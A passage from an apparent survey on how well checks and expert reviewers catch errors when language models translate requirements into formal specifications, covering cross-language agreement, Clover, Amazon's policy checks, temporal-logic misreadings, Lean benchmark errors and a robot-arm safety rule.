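2. The program cuts each seed into fragments in two different ways. One set of fragments becomes the vocabulary of the first language, and the other set becomes the vocabulary of the second. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every seed, but never with the same structure.
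3. The model formalizes the original task ten times in each language.
4. The solver compares the results across the two languages. A specification is acceptable only if it is equivalent to at least one from the other language.

The wrong specification is "the answer is −1, or there is a drop at the answer and no drop after it." In one language, it could consist of three pieces: "the answer is −1, or …", "there is a drop at the answer, and …", and "there is no later drop". In the other, it could consist of four: "the answer is −1, or …", "… and …", "there is a drop at the answer", and "there is no later drop". The first version is a chain, while the second branches at "and", so the model can't turn one into the other by replacing each piece with its counterpart. Dai and colleagues call such languages contrapuntal, after musical counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together.

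Both languages contain fragments of all the seeds, so the model can reuse the good parts of a wrong seed. On HumanEval/135, this was enough for correct specifications in the two languages to match.

But both languages can express the wrong seeds, so the model can still make the same mistake twice. The method relies on the change of notation to produce different errors. Knight and Leveson describe an older experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, which they considered independent only in syntax. The measurements partly support that concern. With two languages, the share of wrong pairs that were equivalent fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on the simple tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder ones. The first drop is small, so a lower correlation between errors may explain only part of the method's advantage.

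### How much better the accepted specifications are

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 short programming tasks from HumanEval+ and 175 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every correct output tested and caught every buggy program. The table shows the share of accepted specifications that were correct. "Voting" accepts the largest group of equivalent specifications, and "roundtrip" accepts those that keep their meaning when translated into English and back.

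| Benchmark | Model | No check | Roundtrip | Voting | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 18.3% | 23.8% | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash | 34.9% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 41.8% | 70.6% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 8.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash | 19.5% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 55.6% |
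| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 28.1% | 41.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |

The paper reports average relative improvements of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench over the strongest alternative, across the three model settings. In percentage points, the average gains are about 5 and 14. Even with two languages, at least 31% of the accepted specifications in every row failed to meet the standard, though some of these failures were only solver timeouts.

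The method also left 70% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 91% of the LiveCodeBench tasks without an accepted specification. This was partly because of the models, whose seeds included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, respectively, so even a perfect filter would have left most tasks unresolved. Both models are small and cheap, and stronger ones would presumably leave fewer tasks unresolved.

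Voting left only 27% and 51% of the tasks without a specification, which complicates the comparison. Each method's score covers only the tasks for which it accepted a specification, and the tasks that passed the two-language check were probably easier. Voting also accepts the largest group of samples, however small. Requiring that group to contain most of the samples would yield specifications for fewer tasks, but they might be right more often.

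Which method is better depends on how much harm a wrong specification would do. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that voting gives a correct specification for about 27% of HumanEval+ tasks and a wrong or unconfirmed one for 46%, compared with about 17% and 13% for the two-language method. The two-language method also uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

Dai and colleagues require that both languages can express every seed and that they never do so with the same structure. To test what these requirements contribute, they built each language from a random half of the seeds, which dropped both requirements. The share of correct specifications fell by 15% in relative terms, or by 34.5% when every task counted equally, so two arbitrary languages are not enough. Because the test dropped both requirements at once, it is unclear which one matters more.

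The method could not remove errors that all the seeds shared. In most cases where it accepted a wrong specification, none of the seeds was correct.

### Clover: code, description and specification

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that compares a program, its formal specification and an English description of the same behavior. Dafny first verifies that the program meets the specification. In each of five further checks, the system gives GPT-4 only one of the three, has it recreate another, and compares the result with the original. It compares programs by running them on test inputs, specifications by proving them equivalent, and English texts by asking GPT-4 whether they match. A program passes only if all six checks succeed.

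Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs, each with one correct version and four that they had deliberately made inconsistent. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct versions with one attempt per check, and 52 with ten. It rejected all 240 inconsistent versions in both cases.

The formal comparison was much stricter than the English one. When only the specification was too weak, recreating it from the description exposed the error in all 60 cases. Translating the weak specification into English and comparing the two descriptions exposed the error in only 13 of those cases with ten attempts, because GPT-4 often overlooked missing information.

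The perfect rejection rate doesn't show that Clover would catch shared misreadings. The researchers inserted these errors themselves, so GPT-4 had no particular tendency to repeat them when it recreated the missing piece. If GPT-4 had misread the description while writing the program and specification, it might well have misread it again during the check. In a more realistic test, GPT-4 wrote both the program and the specification from the description, with 20 attempts per program. Clover accepted a correct version for 39 of the 60 programs and never accepted a wrong one. This is encouraging, but the programs were short exercises with precise descriptions, which leave little room for misreading.

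Clover also found real errors in an existing collection of 50 programs, 33 of which were suitable for it. It accepted 24, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were faulty. In five of the faulty programs, the description contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth the postcondition was too weak.

### Amazon's redundant translations

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses agreement between translations to check chatbot answers against a company's written policies, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first turns the policy into formal rules, which people can review and correct. Whenever the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into the vocabulary of those rules. A solver then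 computes the share of translations that support each claim. By default, the service checks a claim against the policy only if all three translations support it.

The researchers tested the service on 563 questions and answers, three times each, with policies that nobody had reviewed. The table shows how requiring agreement changed the results.

| Translations that must agree | Answers approved | Wrongly approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved |
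|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no comparison | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |

An and colleagues report that requiring agreement raised "soundness" from 98.4% to 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. This measure is useful to a company that wants to know how often its chatbot's answers will be wrongly approved. A customer looking at an approved answer would care more about the share of approved answers that were wrong, which was 5.6%. Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. An and colleagues consider this acceptable because the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person.

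Comparing the translations also can't reveal an error in the formal policy, because all three are checked against the same policy. Human review can catch such errors. In a small test with an airline's refund policy, the service approved 13 answers, 2 of them wrongly, before people reviewed the formal version. After several hours of review, it approved 20, all correctly.

### What disagreement can reveal

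Although agreement between formalizations may be weak evidence that they capture the intended meaning, disagreement proves that at least two of them mean different things. The solver can often provide a specific case where they differ, and that case may reveal a question the text leaves open.

Dai and colleagues found an ambiguity in HumanEval/154, which asks whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it (made by moving letters from the front to the back), occurs inside the first. The description doesn't say what the answer should be if the first word is "abc" and the second is empty. Of 22 usable specifications in ordinary logic, 13 required "true", and the main group that required "false" had only 2. In one artificial language, 8 of 10 required "false", while in another all 10 required "true". The results from one language alone would have suggested that the matter was settled.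 The benchmark's reference program returns "true", but the person who wants the program has to decide whether that is right.

Amazon's service reports ambiguity in a similar way. If the translations don't agree, it shows the user two of them and a situation that satisfies one but not the other. People reviewing the airline's policy found ambiguities themselves. The policy offers a possible refund if a flight is at least five hours late, but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one, which only the airline can answer.

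Formalizations can disagree even when the text is unambiguous. An and colleagues found that disagreement usually pointed to missing or badly defined variables in the formal policy. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, when the two languages produced no matching pair, the solver had often failed to decide whether two specifications were equivalent.

A vote discards the smaller groups, even when one of them has the meaning the user wants. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) compared ways of choosing among formal versions of 20 security rules for Amazon's cloud. According to expert judgments, the version that won the vote was unsafe to enforce in 25% of cases because it allowed something the rule was supposed to forbid.

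In their alternative, a solver orders the versions from strict to permissive. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," a strict version requires certificates from both sides, plus a signed token that permits payments. A weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credential, such as an API key. The program starts with a strict version that a language model classifies as sufficient. It moves to a weaker one only if the model classifies the additional cases it allows as still satisfying the rule.

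A second search runs in the other direction, to find the strongest version that the rule definitely implies. The situations between the two results are still unresolved, and the program describes them with a formula. For the payment service, these might include requests with an API key but no certificate, so the user would have to decide whether an API key is enough.

This method chose a safe version in all 20 cases. When the same model judged each version as a whole, without the ordering, the choice was unsafe in 25% of cases, and the model rejected every version in another 30%. The method guarantees a safe choice only if the model never wrongly approves a step, and a safe version may still be too strict. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices among 152 further statements. The true number may be higher because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged.

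The models can also resolve the differences themselves. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system in which several models formalize a requirement in temporal logic, and a program uses the differences in meaning to guide them toward a common formula. The system reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two most strictly filtered benchmarks, but its developers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. If a requirement is ambiguous, agreement would only show that the models had settled on the same reading, which may not be the user's.

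Models that interpret a request the same way, as they probably would for "remove duplicates", produce no disagreement. *HyperLogic* (2026), a collection of logic problems in Chinese, combines translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but still warns that shared misreadings may remain.

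## What expert reviewers catch and miss

Most automatic checks leave doubtful cases to a person, and researchers measure the checks against human verdicts. Both practices assume that a competent person can read a formal statement and tell whether it is right. Experiments with temporal logic suggest that this is hard even when the rules are short. Experts usually find mathematical statements easier to read, but they miss errors there too, even in benchmarks that many teams have used for years.

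### Judging the rules of a simple game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested the popular claim that people can understand an autonomous system by reading its formal specification. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with numerical time limits. The participants were 62 people, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods. They judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

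- The specification is valid, because blue wins with every plan it allows.
- It is invalid, because it allows a plan with which blue loses.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.

The second answer describes a specification that is too permissive, and the third describes one that contradicts itself or the game.

Participants first learned the notation and answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

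Participants also tended to approve specifications. More often than not, they accepted both the valid ones and the ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets through a rule that permits an accident.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

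Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Someone reading a rule in English still has to work out everything it allows.

### Drawing examples before deciding

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy by making people work through examples. In their game, blue has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

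Two of the three groups had to draw paths for blue before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, a program also checked whether each path satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
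| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. After the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The task may explain part of the result. One losing path proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning paths don't prove that it is valid, because a path nobody drew could still lose. For invalid specifications, participants drew paths that satisfied the specification more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Participants who drew such paths but answered wrongly had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but had not found the way to lose. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught, which is a better way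 to look for failures.

In this experiment, neither familiarity with formal methods nor the validity of the specification made a significant difference to accuracy. The tendency to approve is therefore less certain than it seemed from the first study alone.

### Misreading "until" and "always"

Some mistakes come from the temporal operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk in which a roboticist explained temporal logic incorrectly and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested several classes of students and 29 researchers, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. Many of the questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. The table shows four of the misreadings they found.

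| Rule | What it means | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Red until green | Green comes on at some point, and red stays on up to then | Green may never come on if red stays on forever |
| Red until green | Red may stay on after green comes on | Red must go off when green comes on |
| If red is on, it is on three steps later | This holds at the first moment | This holds at every moment |
| Eventually, red is always on | From some point on, red stays on, but it may flicker before that | Once red first comes on, it never goes off |

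About half of the 57 students in one round made the first misreading when they translated formulas into English, as did 9 of the 11 students in a later round and two of the researchers. Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed the questions that asked whether a formula allowed a particular sequence of lights, and again found that people had more trouble when the correct answer was no.

Participants made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. The researchers got 15% of their translations from logic into English wrong, and the students in the two later rounds got 23% and 24% wrong. When translating from English into logic, the researchers got 28% wrong and the students got 47% wrong in both rounds. This favors having an AI system write the formula and a person read it.

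The same misconception can lead a writer to make an error and a reviewer to miss it. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose an AI system formalizes the elevator rule as "if the elevator is moving, its doors are closed", without "always" in front. The formula restricts only the first moment, so it allows the doors to open later while the elevator is moving. A reviewer who reads an "always" into such formulas, as some of the researchers did, will approve it.

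None of these experiments measured a real engineering review. Most participants in the game experiments had little or no background in formal logic, and they judged an unfamiliar game in a single session. Engineers know their own systems, can run simulations and ask colleagues, and have more to lose than a small bonus. But the rules in the experiments were much simpler than those for a real robot, and winning a game is a clearer goal than most safety requirements. Siu and colleagues do not apply their percentages to real reviews. The results still undermine the idea that a specification is easy to understand just because its meaning is exact.

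### Why mathematics is usually easier to check

Buzzard writes on Xena that a human Lean expert can usually tell easily whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper. This task is easier than the one in the game experiments because the reviewer usually knows the subject and only has to compare two versions of the same claim, not predict everything a rule allows.

Expert review becomes much harder when the statement depends on many new definitions. A proposed addition to the *Formal Conjectures* collection states the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry. The statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks some of the concepts it needs. A reviewer would have to check every definition in that code that affects the statement's meaning, as with the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

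In other cases the reading is easy, but somebody still has to do it. The code for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results leaves out the paper's main theorem. A reviewer can discover this just by finding the headline theorem in the code and comparing it with the one in the paper, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" would not suspect a problem. Buzzard notes that nobody has yet completed the basic checks for many of these papers.

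### How much careful experts miss

The best evidence comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Buzzard, spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and misreadings of the paper. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the files, and checked the models' findings by hand.

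The audits revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. Most of the 50 theorems were relatively easy to state, since Mathlib already had all the relevant definitions for 36 of them. The error rate could be higher for statements that need more new definitions, though 50 statements from one team are too few to establish a general rate. Nobody has found further errors since the release.

For another seven papers, the audits showed that the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ. The claim fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then 0, but the paper omits the condition that ℓ must be at least 2. Specialists supply such conditions automatically, so it is hard to notice when one is missing from the paper and the formal version.

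Reviewers of AI-written statements have reported lower error rates. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts in mathematical optimization compared 494 formal statements with the 20 papers they came from. Two experts examined each paper, and they considered 473 of the statements (95.7%) faithful. Lean accepted complete proofs of all the other 21. In *M2F* (2026), a human expert compared the assumptions and conclusions of textbook theorems with their Lean versions and found nothing to correct.

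When a review finds no errors, the statements may all be faithful, or the reviewer may have missed the ones that aren't. Planting a few known errors among the statements would help distinguish these cases by showing what share the reviewer catches.

### Errors in benchmarks that people had approved

Formal statements can be wrong even in public benchmarks that many researchers depend on. Ospanov and colleagues found that the English and Lean versions differed for more than half of the 488 problems in miniF2F, the benchmark of competition problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which had been impossible to prove.

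In some of these problems, the English text was incomplete, and in others the Lean version included the answer that the competitor was supposed to find, so formalizers did not necessarily mistranslate half of the problems. But many Lean versions were easier than the original, for instance because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. Ospanov and colleagues classified 81 problems as excessively simplified. When they restored the intended difficulty, the success rate of Goedel V2, a strong prover, on these simplified problems fell from 93% to 80% in one half of the benchmark and from 86% to 53% in the other.

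Errors also survive because people copy them. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in almost a third of the reference formalizations in ProofNet, and report that the Lean 4 versions were converted from the Lean 3 originals with minimal changes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants of miniF2F and note that papers often do not specify which one they used. A correction to one variant may never reach the others. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) traces some persistent failures of AI formalizers to faulty references, one of which was vacuous.

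The auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space. It asks for a subspace U that T maps onto the whole range of T and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to 0). The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", a condition that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrongly state the theorem needs. The theorem holds for every vector space because the null space always has a complement (a subspace that shares only the zero vector with it and together with it generates the whole space), and any complement works as U. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise. Whether it is unfaithful depends on how strictly one reads the task.

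Different standards also explain some of the changes Li and colleagues made to ProofNetVerif, where they switched 102 of 471 positive human verdicts to negative. The original reviewers had judged whether a Lean statement matched the English text, while Li and colleagues judged whether it made the same claim as the reference. At least eight of the changes reflect only this stricter standard. Others corrected plain errors. For example, the original reviewers had accepted two statements that a certain space is not locally compact, which are false because the space is compact.

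We can't calculate the original reviewers' error rate from these numbers, because Li and colleagues did not choose the pairs at random or reexamine any negative verdicts. We therefore don't know how many faithful statements the reviewers wrongly rejected.

Reviewers who use the same scale can apply it differently. In the study of textbook translations by Zhang and colleagues, all the reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, but one accepted noticeably more of the translations that the model judges had rejected, while another was about as strict as the models.

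### Giving the reviewer less to read

A reviewer can learn what a theorem claims without reading its proof, as long as the statement does not depend on definitions made for the proof. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) wrote a Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, using only definitions from Mathlib. Claude Code then followed a textbook proof and produced about 5,000 lines of code in nine active days. A reviewer does not need to read that code to know what the theorem claims.

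A Lean expert spent a week reviewing the agent's proof. The proof's overall structure was as expected, but only one of its 62 new definitions was done properly. Some were too narrow to be useful elsewhere, and one just gave a new name to a simple inequality. The agent then spent two weeks responding to the review. It fixed the specific problems the expert had pointed out, but its definitions did not noticeably improve.

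These design faults matter to anyone who wants to build on the code, but they could not change what the main theorem means, because its statement used none of the 62 definitions. If the agent had also written the statement, it could have chosen definitions that made the theorem trivial, and the reviewer would have had to check every definition the statement used.

Keeping the statement in its own short file has a similar advantage because a tool such as comparator can confirm that the proof proves exactly that statement. But the statement must not change after the review. *Paper2Lean* allows some revisions while its system works on the proofs, so its experts review the statements afterward. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research in economics and computation, stores each verdict with the reviewer's identity, the time and a digital fingerprint of the statement. If somebody edits the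 statement later, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Mathlib's reviewed definitions are not always enough. Browning and colleagues examined all 207 papers the journal published in the period they studied, and judged that only 40 had a main theorem that could be stated directly using what was already in Mathlib. The other papers need new definitions, and simple test lemmas help check them.

*Formal Conjectures* caught errors with test lemmas, and Browning and colleagues used an audit prompt that suggests checking special cases of definitions. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, an agent left out a condition at the very end of a long textbook definition, and the first checks missed it. Agents then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can find such an omission by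 tracing what the failed proof depends on. These cases show that test lemmas can catch errors, but not how many errors reviewers would miss without them.

Lean can catch some errors without a reviewer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off the feature that treats undeclared names as variables, as it did with `pi` in sin(π/12), so that Lean reports an error instead.

### Examples, second opinions and AI audits

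The evidence is mixed on whether showing example behaviors beside a formula helps reviewers. Hurley and colleagues found no significant benefit when people drew their own examples, but programmers in the TiCoder experiment judged programs much more accurately after answering questions about test cases. One likely reason is that the TiCoder tests separated right programs from wrong ones, while people who draw their own examples may choose uninformative ones. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a program show reviewers behaviors that only just satisfy a specification, since these are more likely to expose a gap.

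*EconCSLib* gives reviewers a page that shows the paper's statement, the Lean statement and a back-translation by a model that has not seen the paper. This should help people who read Lean slowly. In the first game experiment, however, English versions of the rules did not significantly improve accuracy, so the page may be less helpful to reviewers who understand the words but not their consequences.

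To counter the tendency to approve, Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, instead of showing one and asking whether it is valid. They did not test this idea either.

A second reviewer helps most when neither reviewer knows the other's verdict or what an AI system concluded, though none of the studies here compared blind with open review. Even then, reviewers, like formalizers, can make the same mistake as each other. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the three reviewers accepted the mistranslated theorem about series. Disagreements between reviewers are still useful because they show which statements need a closer look.

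AI audits have the clearest record of finding mistakes that experts missed, with 11 found in the *Annals* statements. But that project had no comparison group, so a second team of human experts might have found the same mistakes. Older models were much less selective. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for six types of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so someone still had to check each one.

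## Safety specifications for the physical world

A Lean theorem about prime numbers relies on a definition that Mathlib's maintainers have reviewed, but no library defines "person" or "near" for a rule about a person standing near a machine. The computer also has to rely on sensors to detect the person and measure the distance. Rules about vehicles and power grids have the same problem. A formula can therefore translate a safety rule exactly and still fail to protect anyone.

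Some researchers want proofs for such systems anyway, because testing alone gives weak guarantees. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the conditions of the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that this conclusion could become wrong if human drivers got used to autonomous cars and drove more aggressively around them.

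### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

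The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. A weaker guarantee is an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable only as computing time increases.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should also over-approximate, meaning that it includes everything the real system might do and probably some things it never will. For example, a model of a brake might allow any stopping time between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds. A proof that covers the whole range also covers the real brake, even if nobody knows its exact stopping time, as long as that time always falls within the range.

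The specification is harder to get right. To require that an AI system never take an action that might plausibly harm a person, someone has to define harm and causation formally. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI program, which runs until the end of 2027. The program originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the program's revised thesis, says that timely international agreement on this has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The program has moved £18 million from training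 AI models to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

In the revised thesis, Ammann also writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which is where the remaining risk lies. The program therefore funds tools that help people state what they want and tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. It also funds monitors that compare a running system with its world model.

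Specifications in this program can be statements about probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Someone has to define "doing nothing". For a robot arm, it could mean leaving the power off. For a power grid controller, doing nothing might cause a blackout, so a controller that caused a slightly smaller blackout would pass.

### One rule for a robot arm

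Suppose a factory's rule is "The arm must stop within 0.2 seconds when a person is near." The arm has one joint. One signal, `near`, is true when a sensor detects a person within a set distance. A second signal gives the arm's velocity in meters per second, positive in one direction and negative in the other.

A first attempt in temporal logic might require that whenever `near` becomes true, the speed is eventually zero. This has no deadline, so an arm that stops an hour later satisfies it. A second version adds the deadline by requiring that the speed is zero at some moment within 0.2 seconds after `near` becomes true.

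That still doesn't require the arm to stop, because an arm that reverses direction has a speed of zero for an instant. The table shows this for two arms that both start at 0.6 meters per second when a person comes near.

| Seconds after `near` becomes true | Velocity of an arm that stops | Velocity of an arm that reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | −0.3 |
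| 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |

The second version accepts both arms, although one has reversed and is moving at full speed again at the deadline. Applying the requirement at every moment while `near` is true would reject that arm if the person stayed near, but would still accept an arm that changes direction every 0.2 seconds.

An obvious repair can fail if the sensor briefly loses sight of the person. It requires that within 0.2 seconds the arm stops and stays still until `near` is false, but "until" is satisfied as soon as its second condition holds, even if the first never has. So if `near` becomes false for an instant during those 0.2 seconds, the requirement is met, even with the arm at full speed. If this happens every 0.15 seconds, the arm never has to stop.

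A better version is: always, if `near` is true, the speed is at most 1 millimeter per second at every moment from 0.2 seconds to 1 second later. In signal temporal logic, this is

`G( near → G[0.2, 1] ( |v| ≤ 0.001 ) )`

where `G` means "always" and `v` is the velocity. This formula rejects the reversing arm. It also keeps the arm still through gaps of up to 0.8 seconds in the sensor's signal. The small tolerance is there because the measured speed of a real arm is rarely exactly zero, so a formula that required zero would be too strict.

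The new formula also keeps the arm still for a full second after `near` was last true, although the English rule doesn't specify when the arm may move again. The factory might want a shorter delay, or might want a worker to press a button first.

### Which checks would expose the faults

Nobody has measured how well the checks from earlier sections work on this rule, but each check's method suggests what it would find.

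| Check | Missing deadline | Arm that reverses | Sensor that misses a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the controller meets the formula | No | No | No |
| Back-translation, compared with the rule | Yes, because "0.2 seconds" is missing | Perhaps, but "reaches zero" sounds like "stops" | No |
| Roundtrip check | Only if a later translation changes the meaning | Only if a later translation changes the meaning | No |
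| Example histories that people have labeled | Yes, if one shows a late stop | Yes, if one shows a reversal | No |
| Comparison of independent formalizations | Yes, if one includes the deadline | Yes, if one requires the arm to stay still | No |

Example histories are the most direct test for the reversing arm. A person who sees the velocities in the table can reject the third column without reading any logic, and a program can then show that the formula accepts it. But somebody has to think to include a reversal. Comparing formalizations can produce this example automatically, unless every formalizer writes "the speed is zero at some moment". Expert review might also catch the fault, though people in the capture-the-flag experiment often misjudged short temporal-logic rules.

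None of these checks would expose a sensor that misses a person. In that case `near` stays false and the formula places no limit on the arm, so the arm can hit someone without violating the formula. Every check in the table compares texts, formulas or histories of signals, so none tests whether `near` matches where people are. A recording of the accident would also pass, because it contains the sensor's own readings. To find the fault, someone needs separate evidence of where people were, for example from a second sensor or a test with a dummy.

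### Three separate questions

The arm rule raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

**Does the formula match the text?** The version that accepts a reversing arm does not match it. Most of the checks in earlier sections test for this kind of mismatch.

The formula's terms need to match the world. The signal `near` should be true whenever a person is within the set distance, but whether it is depends on the sensor, the lighting and what people are wearing.

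**Does the text cover what people care about?** The factory wants to avoid injuries, and requiring the arm to stop within 0.2 seconds when a person is near may not be enough. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.32 meters in that time. If "near" means within 0.3 meters, the person can reach the arm before it has to stop. Stopping can also cause harm, for instance if the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table.

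Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an AI safety conference, describes verification as answering "did I build the system right?" and validation as answering "did I build the right system?" A proof is part of verification, while all three questions about the arm rule are part of validation.

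### How well models translate requirements

Most experiments have measured only whether the formula matches the text. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, translate 15 requirements from seven real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, which produced 450 formulas. The researchers judged every formula by hand and accepted any logically equivalent to a correct one.

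About three-quarters of the formulas were right. The best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 83% of its attempts, and the weakest, GPT-5 mini, in 63%. The researchers' difficulty ratings did not predict the results well. Every model got one "hard" requirement right on every attempt, because its wording closely followed the structure of "if" and "until", but the models succeeded on only 17% of attempts at a "medium" one.

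That requirement allows a manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong formula was "always, if automatic control is on and neither special condition holds, then the override is permitted at the next step." This omits the prohibition on overriding when a special condition holds. In that case the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not the override is permitted. Like the arm rule with a blind sensor, the formula places no limit on the system in the cases where one is needed.

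Many of the other errors also made formulas too permissive. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement and 23 that could be true when the system violated it. Eighteen lacked a temporal operator, and 29 had errors in their basic terms. Some formulas had several faults.

Breaking the task into steps can help. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems, one that turns toward the Sun and one that controls the thrusters. When they asked GPT-4o directly for a formula for each requirement, 49 (43.8%) were right. The model identified 98.5% of the basic facts that the formulas needed, such as "GPS signal is restored", but it mainly had difficulty combining them.

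In the Req2LTL system, a model first breaks the requirement into a tree that shows when it applies, which conditions depend on each other, and what the basic facts are. A program with fixed rules then turns the tree into a formula. With the same model, this raised accuracy to 88.4%, from 65.2% without the tree.

The arm rule could not have been part of this test. The researchers excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 5 seconds", because the logic they used cannot express durations in seconds. Many safety rules depend on such limits, so the results may not apply to them.

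Vague time limits also caused errors. One requirement was to start adjusting a spacecraft's heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL translated this as "eventually". Ma and colleagues say it should have been "at the next step", but how soon that is depends on the length of a step, which the text doesn't give. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, "every request is followed by a grant." The grant could come in the same step, the next step or at any later time, and any of these readings may be the intended one.

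### Connecting words to a system's signals

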